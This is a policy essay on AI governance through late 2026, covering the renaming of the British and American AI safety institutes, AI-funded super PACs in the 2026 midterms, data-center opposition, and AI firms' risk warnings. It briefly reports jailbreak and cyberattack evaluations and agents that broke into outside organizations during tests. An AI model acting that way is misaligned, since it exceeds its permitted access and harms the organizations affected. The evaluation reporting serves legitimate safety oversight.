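Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU signed a declaration that the most capable models could do serious, even catastrophic, harm. Britain and the United States set up their institutes around the time of this meeting. The British institute was meant to "explore all the risks", according to eWeek, from social harms such as bias to people losing control of AI altogether.

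The summits dropped "safety" from their titles before Donald Trump returned to office. The next meeting, in May 2024, was called the AI Seoul Summit, and its declaration gave innovation and inclusivity the same weight as safety. By the time Trump returned, France had also chosen the name AI Action Summit for the third, held in Paris in February 2025. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, Whittlestone calls this a radical change of focus and suggests several possible causes, including changes of government, other urgent priorities and a stronger sense of competition over AI.

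In Paris the American vice president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about opportunity: "I'm not here to talk about AI safety." He warned that heavy regulation could kill a young industry, and said that when a large company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would serve the public or the company. In a less often quoted remark, he added that not all safety concerns should be dismissed. The US delegation did not include the American institute. Neither the United States nor Britain signed the summit's closing statement, which the British government said lacked "practical clarity", according to Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’*.

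### The reasons each government gave

Three days after Vance's speech, Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, announced a new team on criminal misuse and ruled out work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle nevertheless said that the institute's work "won't change". Both statements can be true only if bias had been a small part of the work, and the tests the institute had published by then did mostly concern weapons, hacking and ways around a model's safeguards.

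The American institute became the "pro-innovation, pro-science" Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025, and the tone of this change was much more hostile. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Carvao (2025) found the language somewhat contradictory, since Lutnick promised both to free innovators from standards and to hold them to national security standards.

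Five days before the American institute was renamed, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported a plan that would have kept "safety" in the name and left its duties largely the same. Lutnick had no objection to the idea of safety. According to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, he said at an awards ceremony that week that people want somewhere to go to ask, "Is this a safe model?", and added that the government was not going to regulate it.

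The term "AI safety" had already been removed from some of the American institute's paperwork before the renaming. In March 2025 Wired reported that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the institute, had sent its outside research partners a revised cooperation agreement. It no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills expected of them, and asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". This is stronger evidence of hostility to the term than the renaming, because the government was telling scientists what it wanted them to work on.

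### What happened to the work

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Remit before | All risks, from bias and misinformation to loss of control | Risks to individual rights, public safety and national security |
| Remit after | Serious risks with security implications; no focus on bias or free speech | "Demonstrable" risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons; foreign AI systems |
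| Budget | £100 million to start with in 2023; roughly $80 million a year by 2026 | About $10 million a year before and after |
| Staff | Over 30 technical staff in May 2024; over 100 by late 2025 | Small throughout; its first director left in February 2025, and others have since |
| Published tests before | American models, some jointly with the US institute | American models, jointly with the British institute |
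| Published tests after | Leading models, including American ones | Mainly Chinese models |

The British institute gained more researchers and continued testing. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 drew on tests of more than 30 models. The researchers had found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past a model's safeguards on many kinds of harmful request, for every system they examined. In April 2026 they published results for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release because of its skill at hacking. They tested it on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which they estimated would take a person about 20 hours. It was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

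Bias was the clearest loss from the British institute's remit, but the remit was broader in practice than the press release suggested. Ten days after the renaming, a minister told Parliament that risks might come from "the models themselves" and not only from people misusing them, according to Parallel Parliament (2025). That July the institute launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. Its researchers also went beyond crime by helping to run experiments on political persuasion with nearly 77,000 people.

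The American body kept most of its duties as well. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described its main role as "more or less the same". In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie, writing for an advocacy group that favours AI regulation, was glad that it had kept its core mission. In 2025 the American body's staff found two security flaws in an OpenAI agent, and the company fixed them.

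The choice of models for published assessments changed. In late 2024, the two institutes jointly reported on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In September 2025, the renamed American center published a study of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. Under a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. A later assessment covered GLM-5.2, from another Chinese company, Z.ai. These findings are useful, but an American reader worried about American models would learn little from them.

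The center still examined foreign models for political bias. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 asked it to check Chinese models for agreement with the Communist Party's talking points, and the DeepSeek study did so.

### Why the governments dropped the word

One explanation is that the word "safety" had become associated with one camp. The evidence for this is fairly good in the United States, where officials removed the word from research agreements and from a name they had already drafted, but kept most of the work it described. This was partly because "AI safety" covered both catastrophic risks and the moderation of model output, which many conservatives regarded as censorship of their opinions. Lutnick's complaint about censorship makes sense only for moderation. People who resented moderation could come to dislike the whole term, and researchers who studied bioweapons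 had to find another name for their work.

Lutnick's question about safe models also fits the experiments on solution aversion, in which Republicans accepted a climate warning more readily when the proposed remedy was the free market. He was happy to have the government test for dangers as long as regulation did not follow. If solution aversion was at work here, the new name may have protected the testing by separating it from regulation, which the administration disliked.

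The badge explanation fits Britain less well. Kyle did not attack the old term, and the institute kept its initials. The renaming came three days after Vance spoke and looks like an attempt to please Washington, but there were domestic reasons too. The press release announcing the new name also announced an agreement with Anthropic to use AI in public services, and Kyle said the changes would help to "unleash AI and grow the economy". *Computing* took this as a sign that Britain, like the United States, would rely on lightly regulated innovation for growth.

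Competition, rather than a dispute over wording, explains several of the American center's new duties. Lutnick said it would "evaluate and enhance" American innovation, and he assigned it to oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Like the Atomic Energy Commission, which kept its accident study from the public, the center must both promote an industry and judge its hazards. It has less power to abuse because it can't license anything, so its conflict of interest would show mainly in what it chose to publish about American companies.

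Whittlestone's argument helps explain why testing continued after enthusiasm for safety faded. A government that mainly wants growth or military strength still benefits from knowing what the newest models can do, so it has reason to pay for the tests.

A narrower remit may also have been right on its merits. A body with a hundred researchers can't study every harm, and Britain already had regulators for discrimination and data protection. Testing whether a model helps somebody build a weapon requires secret information that intelligence agencies will share with few outsiders. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) counters that closer ties with the defence establishment are also dangerous, because military use of advanced models creates new weaknesses that attackers can exploit. That is a fair warning about how governments might use AI, but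 it is also a reason to have people inside government looking for such weaknesses.

The American remit has a more serious gap. Lutnick asked the center to look for "covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems but did not mention such behavior in American ones. He also limited evaluations of dangerous capabilities to "demonstrable risks". Nobody can demonstrate a loss of control over future systems in advance, and the first demonstration may be an accident. In the summer of 2026, agents built by American companies broke into outside organizations during tests. The British remit was better suited to such incidents because it explicitly covered risks from the models themselves.

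The British decision looks like a mostly defensible change of priorities, while the American one owed more to dislike of the word "safety" and the regulation people associated with it. Both governments kept testing for the most serious dangers. Researchers who study bias lost more than those who study catastrophe, although "doomers" had been the accelerationists' favourite target.

### The two bodies in late 2026

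The British institute has gained standing since the incidents. In October 2026 the government gave it another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). That is about $156 million, which would fund the American center for more than 15 years. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, spoke of leading the world in "AI safety and security", so the word "safety" was acceptable again. The AI Security Institute is now part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister.

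On 29 November the AI Security Institute's directors wrote to Andy Burnham, prime minister since July (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI's abilities could outrun people's ability to control it. Loss of control was the subject people most associated with the institute's former name, the AI Safety Institute. The directors also said that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). Burnham published the letter the next day. He promised to seek an international agreement on AI safety when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and asked the institute to publish details of new standards (Prime Minister's Office (2026), *We need to draw a line in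 the sand*).

The tone changed in Washington too, but the center benefited less. After AI executives signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". He told reporters that "the other word is a fake word", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* points out that, for now, the order defines the new term as the same technologies that the law already calls AI. Trump also created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and gave it 120 days to study risks, including risks to cybersecurity and biosecurity.

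The center accordingly changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the list of duties from June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

The center's management has been much less stable than its remit. A director appointed in April 2026 lost the job within days, and his successor resigned after a few months, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). By August members of Congress were asking why the center had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, and a White House official blamed poor coordination with the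 Commerce Department. Some critics worry that the White House might politicize the center's decisions and that officials could alter or mute its findings to suit the industry, according to the Associated Press story that ABC News carried. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the center more money and influence. The two former officials who described the new arrangement withheld their names because they feared repercussions for people still working there, and such fear would discourage the candour that a testing body needs.

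Some technical work has still appeared. In October, Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. It came from a partnership announced in February 2025, when the institute still had its original name, and the government chose chemistry as the subject. Scale AI tested about 30 leading models, and they usually answered even the questions they had identified as potentially dangerous, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

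On 24 November the center asked for public comments on a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" means how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. The center had resumed some publishing, but a guide to testing does not show the public how a particular model performed.

OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. In June the science committee of the House of Representatives advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to establish the center in law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Without such a law, the center's name and duties depend largely on the administration in office.

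## AI in the 2026 US midterm elections

On 3 November 2026, American voters gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress. Two political networks that got much of their money from people who build or invest in AI spent a combined total of more than $100 million during the campaign. The midterms are the best evidence so far on whether AI will become a party issue in the United States like climate change, avoid becoming one like GM food, or fall somewhere in between like nuclear power.

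### Two networks funded by one industry

Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and federal preemption, under which a single national law would override state AI laws. According to Scripps News, it had $125 million from donors including Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm fought SB 1047 in California. One of its super PACs, Think Big, supports Democrats, and another, American Mission, supports Republicans. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) traces this approach to Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that built up a huge fund, punished candidates who favoured regulation and rewarded allies in both parties.

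Public First, which wants stricter rules, launched a few months later to counter Leading the Future. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, leads it with Chris Stewart, a Republican. According to Scripps News, its nonprofit arm had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has since called on the industry to slow down, gave $1 million himself. Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's gifts on elections. Such gifts can still help indirectly by paying for other work, which leaves other donors' money free for campaigns.

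The two networks disagree about how tightly the law should bind the companies that build AI, but neither is anti-AI. NDTV Profit describes both as "unabashed promoters of AI", and many of their donors will be richer if AI succeeds. OpenAI and Anthropic are also competitors, so a cynic could see the whole contest as commercial.

Guardrails Alliance, a smaller super PAC founded in June 2026 to oppose groups like Leading the Future, sounds more hostile to the industry. Its founder, Shaunna Thomas, called standing with the tech industry an "absolute catastrophe" for Republicans. But she too asks for regulation, not an end to AI, and her group's main campaigns cost little more than $1 million.

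### The campaign against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a Democratic member of New York's State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. Leading the Future chose him as its first target in November 2025, when he was one of many candidates for an open congressional seat in Manhattan. In *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, Weigel (2025) thought the attack had misfired, because Bores was far from the lead and the attention helped him.

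Leading the Future's spokesman, Josh Vlasto, told Weigel that Bores was a tool of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into AI safety. Bores answered, "It sounds like they're searching for a boogeyman". Vlasto responded to a proposal for safety standards by assigning its author to a hostile group, which is what Russell complains of. But he also made a policy argument, that if America held itself back, China would end up controlling the technology.

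Leading the Future spent about $8 million opposing Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher in the June primary. According to Sledge's analysis of federal records, the two networks spent slightly less on the race, a combined $21.3 million, which was 42% of their total spending on primaries.

It is unclear whether the industry's money defeated Bores. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), so voters who cared about the issue did not have to choose Bores. The networks spent almost twice as much supporting Bores as opposing him, and nobody can say how he would have done if neither network had spent money on the race.

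Under Fairshake's method, a defeat matters mainly as a warning to other politicians. If writing a safety law brings $8 million of hostile advertising, fewer legislators will write one, whatever its merits. That would harm safety work in much the way Russell fears, although the person punished here was a legislator rather than an engineer.

The lesson was less clear than Leading the Future must have hoped. Bores later said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again. So many OpenAI employees objected after the race that Brockman, the company's president, dropped plans to give another $25 million. These employees were opposing a campaign on behalf of their own industry, and Russell's account would lead us to expect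 their colleagues to treat them as traitors. Instead, Brockman gave way to them.

### What the November results can show

NDTV Profit published the fullest tally within days of the vote, when two of Leading the Future's races, including a Senate race in Mississippi, were still undecided.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
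| Candidates backed for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates elected | 41 (85%) | 10 (59%) |

Leading the Future's success rate is higher mainly because it backed many candidates who were going to win anyway. To take an invented figure, if 35 of its 48 candidates were in seats their party could not lose, it won only six of the other 13, or 46%, which is worse than Public First's overall rate. The real number of such seats was evidently large, since Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

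The biggest exception came in the last weeks of the campaign. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

Even this result shows little about AI, because Republicans were losing all over the country. Stan cites a Fortune count in which most of the Republicans backed by either network in the closest races lost. According to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, several of Public First's Republicans lost while its Democrats did better. If Republicans lost whether they favoured strict or light rules, party probably mattered more than AI policy.

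Some of the winners know AI policy. Manny Rutinel, an author of Colorado's AI law, and Scott Wiener, who wrote California's, won House seats with help from Public First. It is harder to tell what Leading the Future gained from its spending. One of the Democrats it helped most, Ben McAdams of Utah, said AI might cure cancer "but it could also destroy our kids" and called for federal guardrails. The network also spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, who then backed state AI rules that its donors oppose.

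The two networks were among the largest single-issue groups in the election, but Fairshake spent $166 million, and Elon Musk alone spent more than $445 million.

### Disliking AI and sorting by party

An issue can be unpopular without being partisan. If 60% of Republicans and 60% of Democrats dislike AI, you can't use someone's party to predict whether they dislike it. Partisan sorting requires the two parties' voters to move apart, and whether polls show this depends on the questions asked.

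In 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats told the Pew Research Center that the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. The parties differed more in their trust in the United States to regulate AI well. According to The Washington Times (2026), 54% of Republicans had at least some trust, compared with 36% of Democrats. Trump was president at the time, so the answers partly reflected trust in his government.

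In the Axios Harris poll, which ranks companies by reputation, OpenAI scored one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. In the 2026 poll, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive in the past year. The Washington Times writes that Democrats have "almost no favorable view" of AI companies, which seems inconsistent with that 35%.

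Anthropic's gap was only one point. Earlier in 2026 Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, after it refused to allow their use in fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. People may be judging AI companies partly by their relationship with the president. This is only a guess, because the poll had not included Anthropic before the dispute, and its earlier gap is unknown.

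AI use is less sorted by party. Bloom and Makridis (2026), in *The Politics of AI*, used a Gallup panel of workers and found that 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently at work in early 2026. Once they compared people with similar education, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Suppose, for example, that 40% of graduates and 20% of everyone else use AI, whatever their party. If graduates make up half of one party's workers and a quarter of the other's, 30% of the first party's workers and 25% of the second's will use AI, even though party itself has no effect on use.

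Bloom and Makridis found one partisan difference that education and occupation did not explain. Through 2025, both parties' voters were about equally likely to fear losing their jobs to AI, but by early 2026 a 4.2-point gap had opened. Dolan (2026) reports in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* that Sophie Borwein and colleagues surveyed about 6,000 Americans and Canadians and also found that beliefs about AI's economic effects line up with existing political preferences. Borwein and colleagues think politicians could easily exploit this.

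Two studies asked people about AI without telling them which side held which view. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 voters for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group that opposes preemption. The survey focused on six states, five of them Republican, and added a national sample. Respondents read statements about AI with the speakers' names removed. About 60% agreed with Pope Leo XIV that AI's builders must cultivate moral discernment, and 44% agreed with the Republican senator Josh Hawley that AI works against the working man. Only 32% agreed with Andreessen that AI may be the best thing our civilization has ever created, and 31% disagreed. The comparison is a little unfair to Andreessen because very few people would object to a call for moral discernment.

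In the other study, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Each person chose between pairs of invented regulatory proposals. The proposals varied at random in three features: whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies would be in charge, and whether the rules would be national or international. Because of this random variation, differences in how often people chose a proposal can be attributed to its features.

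Putting safety first raised the chance that people would choose a proposal by 12 percentage points, from about 44% to 56%. The other two features had about a quarter of that effect. People on the left and the right had similar preferences, but preferences varied by country. In China the preference for safety was too weak to be statistically significant, Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by companies, and Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules.

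These findings show what people want before politicians tell them where their side stands. The proposals carried no party labels, and in Cohen's experiments such labels outweighed nearly everything else. Agreement between left and right in a survey could therefore disappear quickly in a campaign.

In an NBC exit poll in November, two-thirds of voters said AI would do more to harm society than to help it. In the AP Voter Poll of roughly 100,000 voters, about six in ten said it would do more to hurt society, but only about a quarter called AI a "crucial" factor in their vote, and they could call several factors crucial, according to Boston 25 News' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies*. Asked to name the single most important issue facing the country, about four in ten voters said the economy and three in ten said the state of democracy, according to PBS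 News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026).

The similar results from NBC and AP may not be independent, because in 2025 the two shared a single poll with four other news organizations, including CBS News.

### Data centers, electricity bills and jobs

A data center is a building full of computers that train and run AI models, and it is the only part of the AI industry that most people ever see. On election day voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures against them, which ranged from a 180-day moratorium to an outright ban. (NDTV Profit counts 43 cities, so the total depends on what one includes. One of the 41 measures, in Kansas, was about battery storage.)

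In TPM's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, researchers report results from their August survey of 1,000 adults. Some 65% opposed building data centers in their communities, including 76% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans. Asked why, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% the quality of local life and 10% electricity and water bills. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or its industry.

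Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican campaign manager who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that the buildings represent voters' fear of "being replaced by AI". The 13% counts against this, though people asked why they object to a building will naturally talk about the building. Many voters do worry about their jobs. In Toscano and Stone's survey, 27% were fairly or very worried that AI would take theirs within two years, though 47% were not worried at all.

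Democrats tied all this to the cost of living, already their main subject. The Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia included hard-line positions on data centers in their platforms, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had said his state would be the "epicenter of AI development", but he announced a halt to new permits as opposition grew. Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who defeated him, said the pause existed in name only.

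The TPM survey found that opponents of data centers preferred the Democratic candidate for the House by 48% to 25%, even after accounting for party, ideology and demographics. This is a correlation, and voters who had already chosen a Democrat may have adopted the candidate's view of data centers. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* adds that most Republicans also opposed having one nearby and still voted Republican. Majorities of both parties are therefore opposed, but the gap between the parties is 24 points, compared with the one-point gap Pew found in general concern about AI. If AI becomes a party issue, disagreement over data centers is a likely cause.

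It is not obvious that people who worry about catastrophe should welcome this. A town that bans a data center doesn't make anyone test the models more carefully, and the company can build elsewhere. Making companies pay for their own electricity would address one of the main complaints but leave the models just as dangerous. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a weak one on consumers' electricity costs. Legislators who pass such a bill may feel they have dealt with AI.

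On the other hand, anger over data centers has drawn attention to AI from politicians who might otherwise have ignored it. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Joe Biden, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress will now fear voters on this issue more than pro-AI spending. Some candidates connected the subjects themselves. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, who won easily, spoke of tech titans who build bunkers while warning of human extinction. Hoes and Gilardi's experiment suggests that worry about one AI risk doesn't necessarily displace worry about another, though it did not test headlines about electricity bills.

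On balance, the backlash has probably helped safety legislation, because it gave legislators a new reason to hold hearings. It also carries the danger Russell described. Some of safety advocates' new allies want no data centers at all, and engineers who hear both groups demanding restrictions will find it easier to take every warning as an attack.

### Four ways an issue becomes partisan

*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) proposes four triggers that can turn a new issue into a partisan one. The study surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states and examined debates over AI laws that passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. The midterms offer an example of each trigger.

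- Competing definitions of the problem. Many Democrats treated AI as a matter of household bills and billionaires' power, while Trump treated it as a race with China.
- Preferred policy tools. Members of both parties can usually accept a disclosure rule, but they are more likely to split over audits, liability or bans.
- The participation of stakeholders. Leading the Future and Public First brought money and lists of friends and enemies.
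- Placement in a policy subsystem, meaning the committees, agencies and interest groups that handle a subject. A bill about chatbots will meet different friends and enemies as a child-safety measure than as a labour measure.

Legislators can avoid a fight by steering AI policy towards a less controversial policy area, which Jacobson and colleagues call subsystem shopping. This worked well at first, because neither party owned the issue and legislators deferred to nonpartisan experts. Legislators had fewer opportunities to do this as AI became linked to issues that one party already owned, lobbyists coordinated better, and legislators moved from mild measures to stronger ones.

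Kahan gave a similar explanation for the lack of conflict over the hepatitis B vaccine. The evidence for the four triggers as a general theory is weaker. The survey covered fewer than 2% of the more than 7,000 state legislators in the United States, and three states are too few to show which trigger matters most. If strong measures are themselves a trigger, legislators may be able to keep AI out of party politics only by passing weak ones, which would be a problem for safety work.

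Neither party yet had a clear national advantage on AI. In a September New York Times/Siena poll, slightly more voters trusted Republicans than Democrats to handle it (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*).

### Republicans and the fight over state laws

The sharpest disagreement over AI in Congress has been within the Republican Party. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* describes three groups. Skeptics, such as Hawley and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, worry about workers, children and the power of large companies. Techno-optimists, such as Andreessen and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks, want to build AI as fast as possible. They are the smallest group but have the most influence in the White House. Most elected Republicans belong to a pro-business middle group that usually sides with the optimists but does not care much about AI.

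The dispute over whether federal law should preempt state AI laws made the split public. In 2025 all but one Republican senator joined every Democrat in rejecting a ban on state AI regulation. When the proposal returned that autumn, Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman and one of Trump's best-known supporters, wrote that states "must retain the right to regulate". A second attempt to attach the ban to a must-pass bill also failed.

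Trump then tried to override state AI laws without Congress. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), in December 2025 he ordered the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement that would treat laws like Colorado's as preempted where they conflict with federal rules. None of these measures is a statute, and EPIC, a privacy group, says the president and the commission lack the power to override state law.

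The pressure may have worked anyway. In May, Colorado replaced its AI law with a narrower one that relies mainly on notices, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Musk's company xAI. EPIC says the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements.

In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the FRONTIER Act, which would preempt some state laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. It would leave in place state laws that protect minors and rules for companies that only use AI.

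These three areas are the core of most state safety laws, so the effect depends on how strict the federal rules are. On 19 November Trahan proposed what she calls floor preemption, which would let states keep stricter rules. For example, if Congress required an outside audit every two years and a state required one every year, the state's rule would stand, whereas it would lapse under ordinary preemption.

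The sides in the AI debate do not match the parties. For example, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, opposed broad federal preemption at a panel on 1 December but wanted the federal government to deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He plans to reintroduce a bill that would make AI companies publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems.

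### The new Congress

Democrats have begun to act on AI before the new Congress meets in January. House committee leaders have asked five leading AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules*. Maria Cantwell, who is likely to lead the Senate's commerce committee, has called for enforceable safety standards and independent audits before release. Trahan has drafted a bill to make developers liable when an AI system does something that would be unlawful for a person. All three proposals concern what the models might do rather than what they cost to run, which is some evidence that data centers have not distracted Democrats from the larger dangers.

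Passing a law will be much harder than holding a hearing. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) gives the Democrats 256 House seats to the Republicans' 169, and 55 Senate seats to 44, leaving 11 seats across the two houses unaccounted for. (The law firm dates this count to 1 November, two days before the vote, which must be a mistake.) On those figures, a bill would need at least five Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. If Trump vetoed it, overriding him would take two-thirds of each house, or about 34 House Republicans and 12 Republican senators. The bill would need more Republicans if any Democrats opposed it, and Democrats are divided over licensing, liability and taxes on AI.

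In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) hopes the threat of a veto will produce light rules that deal with the main worries. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, similarly said that anyone serious about regulation needs a broad coalition. He is right that regulation needs broad support, but this also favours his side, because a network that wants few new rules needs only enough allies to block a bill. The safe seats may therefore still be useful to it, even though we could learn little about voters from them. Leading the Future has said it will spend again in 2028, and Guardrails Alliance has said it will oppose candidates whom the AI industry backs.

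## AI companies' own warnings in 2025 and 2026

Since October 2025, the heads of leading AI companies have published warnings about their own products, and their critics have mainly accused them of doing it for profit. This mostly contradicts Russell's view that a technology's supporters hide its risks and punish insiders who admit them. House committee leaders now want AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours. If Russell is right, the companies will resist.

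### Sacks's charge and Anthropic's reply

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, published a speech about his fears in his newsletter (Clark, 2025, *Import AI 431*). He described AI systems' awareness of their situation as a symptom of something nobody can fully explain or predict, and said he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading, according to Lee (2025), in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*.

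David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). Regulatory capture usually means a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Sacks meant that Anthropic was frightening officials into writing rules that would hurt smaller rivals. He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy".

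Much as Russell predicted, a prominent supporter of AI attacked an insider for admitting a fear. The supporter called the insider a schemer rather than a traitor, but either charge can discredit a warning.

Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Anthropic's chief executive answered a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He listed the company's work with the government, including a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. He also pointed out that SB 53, the California law Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue, and said Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption.

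The exemption answers most of the charge about startups, but rules can still favour the largest companies. If obeying a safety law cost every company $10 million a year, that would be 2% of revenue for a company that had just reached $500 million, but only about 0.14% for one taking in $7 billion, the annual rate Amodei gave for Anthropic. SB 53 probably costs far less than that. Anthropic had also asked California to weaken the stricter SB 1047 a year earlier, which a company trying to burden its rivals with paperwork would not have done.

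In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) tried to distance himself from the people his critics grouped him with. He criticized "doomerism" and complained that some of the least sensible voices had become the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, calling for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. He wrote that a backlash was inevitable. Russell had said much the same about who ends up speaking for each side.

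It did not placate his critics. By August 2026 Sacks was repeating the charge. Another critic, quoted by Fortune (2026), blamed Amodei for making the public dislike AI, which was hurting business and feeding opposition to data centers. This critic wanted Amodei to present AI more positively, which is close to the attitude Russell suspected behind the AI100 report.

### The Pentagon's ban on Claude

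On 27 February 2026, four months after Amodei cited the Pentagon contract as a sign of cooperation, Trump and Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, announced that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded "all lawful use", according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. In March Hegseth formally found that Claude posed a supply chain risk. His department gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in defense work.

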